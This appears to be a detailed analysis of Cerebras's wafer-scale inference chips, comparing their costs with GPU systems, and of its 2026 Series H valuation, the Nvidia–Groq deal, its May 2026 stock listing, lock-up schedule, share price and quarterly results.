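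Electricity is a small part of the cost. At the higher output, the CS-3s use about 0.38 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, or 4 cents' worth at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware costs far more. Cerebras doesn't publish a price for the CS-3, but estimates run as high as $3 million. On that figure:

- Eight CS-3s = $24 million.
- Output over four years of constant use = 158,701 tokens per second × 126 million seconds = about 20 trillion tokens.
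- Hardware cost = $24 million ÷ 20 trillion tokens = $1.20 per million tokens.

Each of the 160 GPUs would have to cost about $130,000 to match the cost per token of Cerebras's machines, several times the usual price of an H200 including its share of a server. Even if Cerebras could build its machines for half the estimated price, GPUs would probably still be cheaper for bulk work.

When both are set for speed, the result reverses. The GPUs would have to cost less than about $14,000 each to match the wafers, although larger batches would narrow that gap. Cerebras's economic case therefore depends on customers who will pay extra for speeds that GPUs cannot reach or can reach only at great expense. Such customers exist, and OpenAI, for example, sells access to GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second as a special tier. The $23 billion valuation makes sense only if there will be a great many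 of them.

### Splitting the work between two kinds of chip

A model first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer, a stage called decode. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the model can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each weight for all of them. Prefill therefore needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little bandwidth, the opposite of decode.

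Cerebras says its chip would be the fastest at both stages, with a bigger lead in decode, but He and colleagues found that H200s read prompts faster. With both systems set for speed, the H200s read a single user's prompt 1.3 to 2.3 times as fast as the wafers. With both set for total output, the H200s processed 9 to 22 times as many prompt tokens using similar power. Cerebras's own software may do better, but the gap is large.

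The wafers' slower prefill reduces the speed advantage that users notice. At the speeds reported by He and colleagues, if someone sent gpt-oss-120B a prompt of 10,000 tokens and got an answer of 1,000, the wafers would take about 0.3 seconds to read the prompt and 0.6 seconds to write the answer. The GPUs would take about 0.2 seconds to read and 3.6 seconds to write. The wafers would therefore finish about four times as fast, although they write six times as fast.

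The remedy is to run each stage on the chip that suits it. A GPU or similar chip processes the prompt and builds the KV cache, then sends the cache over a network to the wafer, which generates the answer. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt is about 3.3 gigabytes. A CS-3 could receive that in about 0.02 seconds at its full network speed, so the transfer need not cause much delay.

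Cerebras is working on this with AWS and AMD. It expects pairing the CS-3 with Amazon's Trainium3 chip to produce five times as many tokens from the same amount of hardware. AMD (2026) claims up to five times as many tokens per second per watt for its own combination with Cerebras. According to a footnote, the two companies modelled this result for a model with a trillion weights and compared it with a system made only of Cerebras machines, not with GPUs.

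The measurements by He and colleagues suggest that a gain of this size is plausible for long prompts. These are the energy costs for gpt-oss-120B with a 1,000-token answer, using the settings for total output:

| Prompt length | Wafers only | GPUs for prefill, wafers for decode | GPUs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 7,780 joules | 1,650 joules | 1,770 joules |
| 1,000 tokens | 2,010 joules | 1,400 joules | 1,520 joules |

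Splitting the work cuts energy use to less than a quarter of what the wafers need alone for the long prompt, and saves about 30% for the short one. Either way, the combination uses only slightly less energy than GPUs alone, but each user gets the answer several times as fast.

Splitting the work fixes a weakness, and because coding tools often send very long prompts, it could greatly reduce Cerebras's costs. However, part of each sale then goes to another chipmaker. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports that Cerebras announced a similar arrangement with Nvidia on 1 December 2026, using Nvidia's GB300 system for prefill and the CS-3 for decode. The report gives no benchmarks, power figures or customers.

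### The CS-4

Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4 on 18 August 2026, six months after the Series H round closed. Each of its three WSE-3 Turbo wafers has the same number of cores and transistors as the WSE-3. Each also still has 44 gigabytes of memory, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*, so a model needs as many wafers as before.

The extra speed comes mainly from supplying more power to each wafer. Cerebras moved the parts that convert electricity to the chip's voltage to within half a millimetre of the wafer, compared with about 50 millimetres on an ordinary GPU board. The shorter path wastes less power, and each wafer can take twice as much. The wafer can then run at a higher clock speed without overheating, as StorageReview explains. Each wafer's memory bandwidth has roughly doubled, to 43 petabytes per second.

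Cerebras claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. It generates more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on gpt-oss-120B, according to 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), which repeats the company's figures. That is about 2.5 times the CS-3's speed. If the 30-times claim refers to this model, the GPU system in the comparison generated only about 147 tokens per second, which is slower than all four clouds in Cerebras's April comparison. The CS-4 would be just under 10 times as fast as the fastest of those clouds.

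The company also claims that the CS-4 produces up to ten times as much output per watt as the CS-3. Only a little of this can come from the hardware. A CS-4 draws about 125 to 135 kilowatts, so it has about 23% to 33% more memory bandwidth per watt. The rest would have to come from better software, larger batches or a comparison at a speed where the CS-3 can serve very few users.

Faster links between wafers may be the more important change. Cerebras says the delay has fallen to 2 microseconds, from about 5, and that the CS-4 can run models with more than 10 trillion weights at over 1,000 tokens per second. At that speed, each token has to be ready in 1,000 microseconds. A 10-trillion-weight model at 8 bits needs at least 228 wafers, and each token has to pass through all of them:

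- Delay at 5 microseconds a link = 228 × 5 = 1,140 microseconds.
- Delay at 2 microseconds a link = 228 × 2 = 456 microseconds.

Sending data over the old links would by itself take longer than the target allows, unless the model used speculative decoding or fewer bits. The new links leave just over half the time for calculation. But one copy of the model would take up 76 CS-4s and draw about 10 megawatts.

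## What rival inference chip companies were worth at the time

Investors could compare Cerebras's $23 billion valuation with those of other companies selling fast inference from on-chip memory. The closest comparison was Groq, a Californian company that Jonathan Ross founded in 2016 (unrelated to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot). Like Cerebras, Groq keeps a model's weights in SRAM, but it spreads them across many small chips. Its first chip held about 230 megabytes, so matching the memory of one Cerebras wafer would take roughly 190 of them.

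In September 2025, the same month Cerebras began raising money at an $8.1 billion valuation, Groq (2025) announced that it had raised $750 million at a post-money valuation of $6.9 billion. Three months later, Nvidia agreed to a deal with Groq worth about $20 billion.

### What Nvidia bought

On 24 December 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced a "non-exclusive licensing agreement" rather than an acquisition. Nvidia could use Groq's chip technology, and Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff would move to Nvidia. Alex Davis, whose firm was a large investor in Groq, said Nvidia was getting all of Groq's assets except its cloud business, according to CNBC's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion*.

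The accounts in Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describe something narrower. Nvidia took a licence and hired employees, and it bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products. The price had three parts, the last of which comes from a shareholder lawsuit that 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026) describes:

- Cash paid at closing = $13.0 billion.
- Cash due within a year = $4 billion, including interest.
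- Nvidia shares for the Groq employees who joined it = about $3 billion.

Nvidia still owed almost all of the second part in late April 2026.

In its accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the cash it paid, as goodwill, which is the part of a purchase price left over after a buyer has valued everything it can identify. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology.

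That split is little indication of what Groq's designs could earn, because a design that is cheap to copy can still be very profitable. But it makes the deal a poor guide to the price of a finished chip. Cerebras's investors were buying part of a company with its own products, customers and contracts, none of which Nvidia got from Groq.

Most of Groq's staff seem to have moved to Nvidia, around 90% according to Axios' *Nvidia deal a big win for Groq employees and investors* (2025). Nvidia would pay them cash for the shares they had already earned and replace the rest with Nvidia stock that they would earn over time. About 50 people would get everything in cash. A later Korean report by 권 (2026), *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전*, puts the number at 150 to 200 engineers, which may leave out other staff.

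### Why the deal was a licence

The obvious explanation is competition law. Nvidia has roughly 90% of the market for high-end data centre GPUs, and American regulators normally review a large takeover before it closes. In a March letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the company appeared to be avoiding that review while acquiring Groq "in all but name". They argued that a non-exclusive licence was worth much less to anyone else once Groq's engineers had left.

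Nvidia had done a similar deal in September 2025, when it spent more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica, a maker of networking chips, and hire its chief executive. The US Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether the Groq deal sidestepped merger review and restricted competition.

In October 2026, two former Groq employees who left before the deal but kept their shares sued the company's directors and a former officer in Delaware. They allege that the directors held no shareholder vote and ran no process to get the best price, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They also object that the $17 billion licence fee counted as taxable income for Groq, 金融界 reports. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought considerable value to investors and staff.

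Groq's owners as a group probably received well under $20 billion for what they gave up, although they also kept the company. This matters for anyone using $20 billion as a benchmark. At the 21% federal rate, Groq could owe up to $3.6 billion in tax on a $17 billion fee, though past losses and other deductions would reduce that. If Nvidia had bought the shares instead, Groq would not have owed tax on the price. Another $3 billion went to employees who had to stay at Nvidia to earn it.

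### Nvidia's approach to Cerebras

On 2 February 2026, the day before the date on Cerebras's funding announcement, Reuters reported in *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026) that Nvidia had approached several companies with SRAM-heavy chips, including Cerebras and Groq, about a possible acquisition. Cerebras declined and made its deal with OpenAI instead.

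OpenAI had been looking for other suppliers since 2025. Seven people told Reuters that it was unhappy with how fast Nvidia's hardware handled certain work, such as writing software. One said staff blamed Nvidia's GPUs for some of the weaknesses of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI was talking to Cerebras and Groq, but Nvidia's licensing deal ended the talks with Groq, according to one source.

One source said the new hardware would eventually supply about 10% of OpenAI's inference computing. That would be a very large order for a company of Cerebras's size, but it would not replace Nvidia. OpenAI said publicly that Nvidia still ran the vast majority of its inference and gave the best performance for the money.

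Nobody has reported whether Nvidia named a price when it approached Cerebras. Nvidia's approach shows that the leading chipmaker wanted this kind of technology and that Cerebras preferred to stay independent, but not that anyone would have paid $23 billion for the whole company. After the Groq deal, Nvidia also had less reason to come back with a higher offer.

It is hard to tell how much the Groq deal affected the Series H price, because Cerebras signed its OpenAI contract on 24 December, the same day Nvidia and Groq announced their agreement. Investors negotiating with Cerebras in January could take both deals into account, and both would have pushed the price in the same direction.

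A simple calculation shows how far the Groq deal alone could have taken them:

- Rise in Groq's price = $20 billion ÷ $6.9 billion = 2.9 times.
- Cerebras's Series G valuation × 2.9 = $8.1 billion × 2.9 = $23.5 billion.

That is very close to the price investors agreed to. It may be a coincidence, and no investor has said that they arrived at $23 billion this way. But this method could explain the jump in valuation since September, as could the OpenAI contract.

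### Other companies that raised money

Several younger or smaller companies were also raising money to compete with Nvidia. In January 2026, the press reported that Etched had raised about $500 million at a valuation of about $5 billion. Etched designs a chip that runs only transformers, the type of model behind nearly all chatbots. In February, MatX, founded by two former Google chip engineers, announced a $500 million round without giving a valuation. Positron, which already sold an inference machine, announced a $230 million round at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

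SambaNova had been selling AI machines for years. Investors valued it at about $5 billion in 2021, but in December 2025 Intel was reportedly in talks to buy it for about $1.6 billion including debt. The talks ended without a deal, and in February 2026 SambaNova announced that it had raised $350 million from investors including Intel.

The table compares these prices with those of Groq and Cerebras. Groq's revenue figures come from Sacra's *Groq Acquisition Clears Path For Cerebras*, and the 2025 figure is a projection.

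| Company | Date | Money raised or paid | Valuation | Revenue or stage of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, private round | September 2025 | $750 million | $6.9 billion | About $90 million in 2024, $500 million projected for 2025 |
| Groq, Nvidia deal | December 2025 | About $20 billion | About $20 billion | As above |
| Etched | January 2026 | About $500 million | About $5 billion | No known sales |
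| Cerebras, Series H | February 2026 | $1.0 billion | $23 billion | $510 million in 2025 |
| Positron | February 2026 | $230 million | Over $1 billion | First machine on sale, own chip in design |
| MatX | February 2026 | $500 million | Not disclosed | First chip planned for 2027 |
| SambaNova | February 2026 | $350 million | Not disclosed | Machines on sale |

Cerebras's $23 billion valuation was the highest, about 15% above what Nvidia agreed to pay in the Groq deal. Among companies selling small stakes to investors, the next highest valuation was Groq's $6.9 billion, set before the Nvidia deal.

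### Comparing the multiples

Groq had also attracted interest from investors at a valuation of roughly $14 billion before it signed with Nvidia, according to Reuters. No round took place at that price. It is still useful, because it suggests what financial investors might have paid for a minority stake in Groq. Against projected 2025 revenue, the three prices for Groq work out as follows:

- September round = $6.9 billion ÷ $500 million = 14 times.
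- Investor interest = $14 billion ÷ $500 million = 28 times.
- Nvidia deal = $20 billion ÷ $500 million = 40 times.

The round valued Cerebras at about 45 times its 2025 revenue, a slightly higher multiple than Groq's in the Nvidia deal and much higher than investors were reportedly willing to pay for a stake. At 28 times revenue, Cerebras would have been worth about $14.3 billion.

These multiples depend heavily on a projection of Groq's 2025 revenue. If that revenue were only $250 million, each multiple would double, and Cerebras would look cheap beside the Nvidia deal. Nvidia's price was 222 times Groq's 2024 revenue of $90 million. The projection also implies that Groq's sales were growing more than fivefold in a year, while Cerebras's grew by 76%. Investors normally pay a higher multiple for faster growth, so the gap between the two companies is harder to explain by their past sales.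 The most likely reason for it is the OpenAI contract, which Groq did not have.

A more basic problem with the Nvidia multiple is that Nvidia took over none of Groq's customer contracts. It was paying for what Groq's engineers and technology could add to its own business. A small improvement to products that sell on Nvidia's scale can be worth more than everything Groq would have sold alone. Nvidia made a net profit of $120.1 billion in the year to January 2026, so the $17 billion in cash was about seven weeks' profit. It may also have paid partly to keep Groq's chips away from OpenAI, a benefit that no financial investor would get.

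A buyer that gets control of a company usually pays more per share than one that buys a few per cent, because it can decide what the company does. Nvidia's price was about 43% above the $14 billion that investors had in mind. The Series H investors bought a little over 4% of Cerebras without gaining control. Paying a multiple like Nvidia's for a minority stake makes sense only if Cerebras could grow enough on its own to justify the price or a later buyer would pay even more.

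Valuation multiples are not useful for Etched and MatX, because their investors were betting on whether a chip would work, when it would arrive and who would buy it. Cerebras had shown years earlier that its chips worked, so a higher valuation was reasonable, but Etched's $5 billion valuation doesn't indicate how much higher.

### Scarce technology or eager money

One explanation for these prices is scarcity. Very few companies had chips that could produce answers much faster than GPUs and had already run them for paying customers. Even Nvidia, which knew how hard such chips are to design, chose to pay for Groq's team. The deal also meant that Cerebras no longer had to compete with an independent Groq for OpenAI's business.

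The other explanation is that investors wanted a share in almost any challenger to Nvidia. A valuation of $5 billion for a company with no known sales fits this view, as does the speed at which prices rose. Altimeter and 1789 Capital both owned shares in Groq and bought into Cerebras's Series H round a few weeks after the Nvidia deal, when Groq's shareholders were due most of their cash. They may have invested because they understood the technology well, or simply because they hoped for another return like the one from Groq.

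SambaNova is the best evidence that investors and buyers were selective. It had working machines and customers, yet its reported takeover price was less than a third of its 2021 valuation. That same month, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for Groq's technology and staff. They may have been swayed by a good story as well as by results, since Etched had fewer results to show than SambaNova.

Nvidia's later actions suggest that the technology was worth having. On 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal, it announced the Groq 3 LPX, an inference system designed to work alongside its next generation of GPUs. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that the system reached that stage in August. Nvidia probably would not have moved so fast if it had only wanted to get rid of a competitor. Whether the system will earn back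 $17 billion is still unknown.

Nvidia has in effect endorsed the case for SRAM, which helps Cerebras, but it now also competes with Cerebras by selling an SRAM system, and it has far more customers and money. OpenAI also agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia, as Warren and Blumenthal noted. That is four times what it has committed to buy from Cerebras. OpenAI announced the purchase on 27 February, after the Series H investors had set their price.

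Groq has become a much smaller company and an Nvidia customer. In June 2026, it raised $650 million to expand its inference cloud, partly with Nvidia's LPX machines (Groq, 2026). It raised another $350 million in August at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia planning to take part. Groq called the August round a "Series A", the usual name for a start-up's first big round. If the valuation includes the money from both rounds, investors valued the rest of the business at about $2.5 billion. Groq had 13 data centres and 54 megawatts of capacity, and said it served six million developers.

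Groq's deal with Nvidia left shareholders with a $2.5 billion cloud business, which is more than the "shell" that plaintiffs in Delaware say remained. But it is only about a third of what all of Groq was worth in September 2025, even though the inference market had grown since. Most of Groq's value to investors had evidently been in its chip designers. Cerebras still has its chip designers, but it has to pay to keep them from competitors that can spend as Nvidia did.

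## The stock market listing of May 2026

On 17 April 2026, ten weeks after announcing the Series H round, Cerebras filed for a stock market listing again, without giving a price or a number of shares. In an initial public offering (IPO), banks known as underwriters collect orders from investors, then agree a single price with the company for all the shares on offer. Trading on the exchange starts afterwards. Cerebras raised its price twice in nine days:

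| Date | Shares offered | Price per share | Money raised | Price against Series H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 28 million | $115 to $125 | $3.2 to $3.5 billion | 29% to 40% higher |
| 11 May | 30 million | $150 to $160 | $4.5 to $4.8 billion | 69% to 80% higher |
| 13 May | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion | 108% higher |

The underwriters also had an option to buy another 4.5 million shares from Cerebras at the offer price less their fee. Underwriters typically sell such extra shares at the start. If the price then falls, they buy shares back on the market, which supports the price, and if it rises, they use the option. Cerebras's underwriters used the full option, so the company sold 34.5 million shares for $6.38 billion and kept about $6.22 billion after fees and costs (Cerebras, 2026). All the shares were new, so no existing shareholder sold any in the offering.

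Levine (2026) reports in *How Cerebras Disrupted Chips—and Maybe the Future of IPOs* that Feldman said nothing in particular had happened to push the price up. Feldman thought many investors had not looked at Cerebras seriously before and came to see that it had a unique advantage. Levine also pointed to a fierce rally in chip shares at the time. The company's business can hardly have changed much in nine days, so most of the increase probably reflected how many investors turned out to want shares.

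### Which shares the market values count

Press reports of Cerebras's value in its first two days on the market range from $56 billion to more than $100 billion. They differ because they use different share counts as well as different prices.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $185 | Value at the first close, $311.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued shares, including the 30 million new ones | 215.1 million | $39.8 billion | $66.9 billion |
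| Plus the underwriters' extra shares and non-voting shares issued in 2026 | 223.3 million | $41.3 billion | $69.5 billion |
| Fully diluted | 305 million | $56.4 billion | $94.9 billion |

Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026) gives a value of $67 billion, which matches the first row. Reuters' *Cerebras prices IPO at $185 per share to raise $5.55 billion* (2026) gives a fully diluted value of $56.43 billion, which implies 305.0 million shares at $185 each. Figures above $100 billion come from multiplying a similar share count by the opening price of $350.

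Cerebras does not publish a fully diluted share count, but its figures add up to 305.3 million shares, including all options and staff awards, OpenAI's full warrant, and 9 million shares that the founders receive only if they meet market-based conditions. Amazon's warrant would add 2.7 million.

The $23 billion Series H valuation was also fully diluted and probably included most of OpenAI's warrant, so it is best compared with the $56.4 billion figure. By that measure, the valuation rose 145% in just over three months, while the share price rose 108%. The rest of the increase came from new shares, mainly the 30 million in the offering.

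### The first day of trading

Trading began on 14 May at $350, 89% above the offer price. The shares rose as high as $385 and closed at $311.07, up 68% from the offer price.

Few shares were available. The offering made up about 15% of the company, and employees could sell another 2.5 million shares that day. Reuters reported orders for more than 20 times the shares on offer, and Feldman said 25 times. True demand was probably lower, because investors in a popular offering often order more shares than they want, expecting to receive only a fraction. Even so, many investors got far fewer shares than they wanted and could buy the rest only on the market.

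TensorFeed (2026), an AI news site, argued that the underwriters had "left a lot of money on the table". The first close gives a measure of how much:

- First-day gain for buyers in the offering = 34.5 million × ($311.07 − $185) = $4.35 billion.
- Shares needed to raise $6.38 billion at $311.07 = 20.5 million, instead of 34.5 million.

At that price, Cerebras could have raised the same amount by selling 14 million fewer shares, equal to about 6% of the company. Selling those extra shares diluted the existing shareholders, including the Series H investors.

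Critics of IPOs often point to the underwriters' incentives. The banks earned 2.35% of the money raised, or about $150 million, so a higher price would have increased their fee. But the clients to whom they allotted shares gained 29 times as much as the banks earned, and those clients may reward a bank with other business. Cerebras's managers could also favour people they knew, because the underwriters reserved up to 1.5 million shares for long-serving employees and others the managers chose, possibly including friends, family and business partners. Those shares would have gained $189 million by the first close, and most of the buyers were free to sell them at once.

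The main reply is that Cerebras might not have found buyers for all 34.5 million shares at the first-day closing price of $311. A closing price reflects only that day's trades, and a few eager buyers can push it up when most owners cannot sell. The shares fell 10% the next day, to $279.72, according to the Miami Herald's *Cerebras stock faces 10% drop reality check after massive IPO debut*. Cerebras kept the money it raised, but six months later its shares were worth little more than half the $185 offer price, a heavy loss for investors who had bought at that price and held on.

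Cerebras could probably have sold its shares for somewhat more than $185 each in May. After it set the price but before trading began, bets on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid pointed to an opening near $277, according to Stocktwits' *Cerebras IPO Blew Past Every Estimate*. The shares were still well above $185 in August. But they had fallen since their first close, which makes that close a poor estimate of what the company was worth, so the $4.35 billion is best treated as an upper limit on what Cerebras gave up that day.

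### What the Series H investors had gained

The listing more than doubled the value of the Series H shares within four months of their sale, and on the first day of trading the shares rose to 3.5 times the price investors had paid.

| | Paid | Value at $185 | Value at $311.07 | Gain at $311.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Series H investors | $1,014 million | $2,108 million | $3,544 million | $2,530 million |
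| Benchmark's Series H shares | $225 million | $468 million | $786 million | $561 million |

Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) reported that Benchmark's whole stake, which had cost $268 million, was worth $5.5 billion at the close of the first day of trading. Only about 11% of that gain came from its Series H shares, and the rest came from older shares bought at much lower prices.

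### Why they could not sell

These were gains on paper because the investors had agreed to a lock-up, a promise to the underwriters or the company not to sell for a set time after a listing. Usually all the shares become free after about six months. Cerebras released them in stages, which it sets out from page 189 of the prospectus:

| Date | Shares released | Part of an outside investor's holding free by then |
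|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 2.5 million, employees only | 0% |
| 15 May | 2.5 million, employees only | 0% |
| Second trading day after first-quarter results | 27.7 million | 15% |
| Second trading day after second-quarter results | 36.4 million | 32% |
| 19 August, 2 and 16 September | 14.6 million each time | 52% |
| 30 September, 14 and 28 October | 19.4 million each time | 78% |
| 9 November | All the rest, roughly 47 million | 100% |

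Some shares could be sold from 15 May if the stock closed its first day of trading more than 33% above the offer price, or over $246, which it easily did. Axios reported that about 30 million shares, including some held by directors and officers, would become available for sale that day. That figure seems to combine two releases, since 27.7 million of those shares could not be sold until the first-quarter results were out.

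The final date was 180 days after the prospectus or the second trading day after the third-quarter results, whichever came first. The results came out on 12 November, so the 180 days ended first.

Series H investors also faced a restriction under Rule 144, an American securities rule. Before they could sell their unregistered shares to the public, they had to have owned them for at least six months, and Cerebras had to have been subject to public reporting requirements for at least 90 days. The six months ended in late July for the earliest buyers and in August for the last, and the 90 days ended around 11 August. The lock-up released 15% of their holdings before then, but they could not sell until about mid-August unless Cerebras registered their shares sooner. They could not demand registration until November.

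An investor with influence over the company faces tighter limits on selling. In any three months, it can sell no more than 1% of the Class A shares (about 300,000 at the time of the listing) or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. Benchmark may fall under this rule because it has a partner on the board.

Feldman told Levine that the stages would add shares to the market in an orderly way rather than "over a cliff". Shares of Figma, a design software company that listed in July 2025, had dropped as the end of its lock-up approached. Six months after the offering, they were 35% below the offer price.

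### Who controls the votes

Buyers in the offering received Class A shares, which have one vote each. Earlier investors' preferred shares, including Series H, became Class B shares with 20 votes each. OpenAI's and Amazon's warrants are for Class N shares, which have no votes. The classes have the same rights except for voting and conversion.

After the listing, Class B shares made up 85.3% of all shares and carried 99.2% of the votes. The public buyers paid more than twice as much per share as the Series H investors and together held less than 1% of the votes.

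No one person or firm controls Cerebras. Fidelity had the most votes, with 10.9%, followed by Benchmark with 9.4%, Foundation Capital with 8.2% and Eclipse with 7.2%. Feldman had 5.4%. Together, the directors, executives and holders of more than 5% had 50.8% of the votes with 38.1% of the shares, so they could decide most shareholder votes if they agreed.

The balance is likely to shift towards the founders. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so investors who sell give up 19 of every 20 votes, which increases the voting power of those who stay. Suppose every Class B holder except Feldman and Lie sold. The two own about 12 million shares, including those of their spouses and family trusts but not their options:

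- Votes of Feldman and Lie = 12.0 million × 20 = 240 million.
- Votes of everyone else = 211 million × 1 = 211 million.

They would have 53% of the votes with about 5% of the shares. This is an extreme case, but venture funds normally sell their holdings or hand them to their own investors within a few years of a listing. All remaining Class B shares convert to Class A six months after the last of four named founders has left both the staff and the board.

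### OpenAI's $40 billion threshold

OpenAI can earn 5.6 million of its warrant shares once Cerebras's 30-day average market value passes $40 billion. Before the listing, that required a share price of about $219. The new shares reduced it to about $179:

- Price needed = $40 billion ÷ 223.3 million shares = $179.

The required average of $179 was below the offer price, so OpenAI would meet the condition as long as the shares did not fall much after the listing. They closed at $279.72 on the second day and traded at $262.06 on 12 August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CBRS Archives*. The average therefore very probably passed $179 during the summer. If so, OpenAI earned shares worth about $1 billion at the offer price and can keep them even though Cerebras's market value later fell well below $40 billion.

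### The share price up to December 2026

By early November, Cerebras had lost almost all the value it had gained since Series H. Some prices in the table are approximate because the press gave them only as percentages.

| Date | Share price | Against Series H ($89.02) | Against the offer price ($185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May, close | $311.07 | +249% | +68% |
| 15 May, close | $279.72 | +214% | +51% |
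| 12 August | $262.06 | +194% | +42% |
| 6 November, close | about $90 | +1% | −51% |
| 11 November, close | about $102 | +15% | −45% |
| 12 November, close | about $98 | +10% | −47% |
| 30 November, close | about $100 | +12% | −46% |
| 1 December, 10:40 a.m. | $126.11 | +42% | −32% |

The shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 12 August and 6 November. During that time, the six releases with fixed dates freed 102 million shares, almost three times as many as Cerebras had sold in the offering. The new supply probably pushed the price down, but it was not the only cause, because investors were also worried about the scale of AI spending and Cerebras was late in delivering computing to OpenAI. Nvidia, which had no lock-up, was about 29% below its October peak by 11 November.

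Cerebras's shares rose instead of falling again when the lock-up ended on 9 November with the last and largest release. They gained 12.7% from the close on Friday 6 November to the close on 11 November, while Nvidia fell 6.9%, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). Traders had known the date since May, so those who expected a fall had probably sold beforehand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also resigned that week, which may have helped a competitor's shares.

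Feldman's staged lock-up avoided a sudden drop on its last day. But six months after the offering, Cerebras's shares were 47% below their offer price, a bigger loss than Figma's at the same point. The two companies are too different for this comparison to show whether a single release date would have been worse.

Series H investors could probably first sell under Rule 144 in mid-August. An investor who sold then may have received nearly three times the purchase price, but only for about a third of the holding. More than a fifth of the holding was still locked up on 6 November, when the share price was within about a dollar or two of what the investor had paid. At that day's close, the whole round's paper gain had shrunk from $2.5 billion to around $15 million.

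The listing raised about $5.8 billion for Cerebras after costs and $416 million of tax on employees' shares. Because Cerebras now had this money, a share price of $90 in November also implied a lower value for the rest of the business than $89 had in February.

- Issued shares at the Series H price = 182.6 million × $89.0156 = $16.3 billion.
- Issued shares on 6 November = 223.3 million × $90 = $20.1 billion.
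- The same without the listing money = $20.1 billion − $5.8 billion = $14.3 billion.

By this estimate, the stock market valued the rest of Cerebras about 12% lower than the Series H investors had. The estimate uses the share count from the listing for November, but Cerebras has probably issued more shares to staff since the listing, so the gap may be smaller.

The price recovered in two jumps. It rose about 17% on 13 November, after Cerebras reported an unexpected adjusted profit and raised its sales forecast, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). That gain had disappeared by the end of the month. On 1 December, the partnership with Nvidia sent the shares up by between 19% and 27% at different times of the day, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). At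 $126.11, the Series H investors had a paper gain of about $420 million on any shares they had kept, including $94 million for Benchmark, while buyers in the offering were still down by about a third.

No shareholder lawsuit over the falls in the share price appears to have become public by early December. Anyone who paid $185 in the offering and still held the shares had a loss, but American law allows such buyers to claim compensation only if the prospectus misstated or left out something important. The delays in supplying OpenAI would be an obvious subject for a claim, though the prospectus had warned that OpenAI could cancel if Cerebras delivered late.

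## Sales, margins and data centre capacity since the listing

Cerebras has published three quarterly results since its shares began trading in May 2026. Its core revenue for the first nine months of the year was $632.1 million, 24% more than its revenue in all of 2025. Over the same period, it lost more than $600 million under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules.

Most of the figures below come from the company's releases and, for the third quarter, from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) and 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

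| Millions of dollars, except margins and backlog | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Cloud and other services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Hardware | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| GAAP operating margin | −8% | −265% | about −106% |
| GAAP net loss | −14.0 | −450.5 | about −161 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
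| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | about 34% or more |
| Core operating margin | −2% | −16% | −14% |
| Core net loss or profit | −2.5 | −6.9 | +29.8 |
| Backlog at the end | not given | $25.4 billion | $26.1 billion |

Cerebras used to sell mainly hardware but now earns most of its revenue from renting out computing. Cloud and other services made up 67% of GAAP revenue in the third quarter, up from 30% in 2025. Hardware sales fell 29% from a year earlier. According to 杨's *Cerebras电话会*, managers told analysts in August that shipment dates move hardware revenue between quarters and that total core revenue is a better guide.

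### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Cerebras did better than it had forecast in both quarters for which it gave guidance as a listed company.

| Quarter | Core revenue forecast | Result | Core operating margin forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | about $194 million | $209.9 million | −32% to −30% | −16% |
| July–September | $214 to $216 million | $230.9 million | −25% to −23% | −14% |
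| October–December | $310 to $330 million | not yet known | close to break-even | not yet known |

Cerebras also raised its forecast of core revenue for the year twice, from $855–865 million in June to $880–890 million in August and $940–960 million in November. The November forecast would mean growth of 84% to 88% over 2025. To meet it, core revenue would have to rise 34% to 43% from the third quarter to the fourth. Analysts had expected only $271.2 million for the fourth quarter.

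A newly listed company has good reason to forecast cautiously, because investors punish missed forecasts. Margins may have been better because Cerebras ran its business more cheaply than planned, or because data centres opened later than planned, which would postpone their costs.

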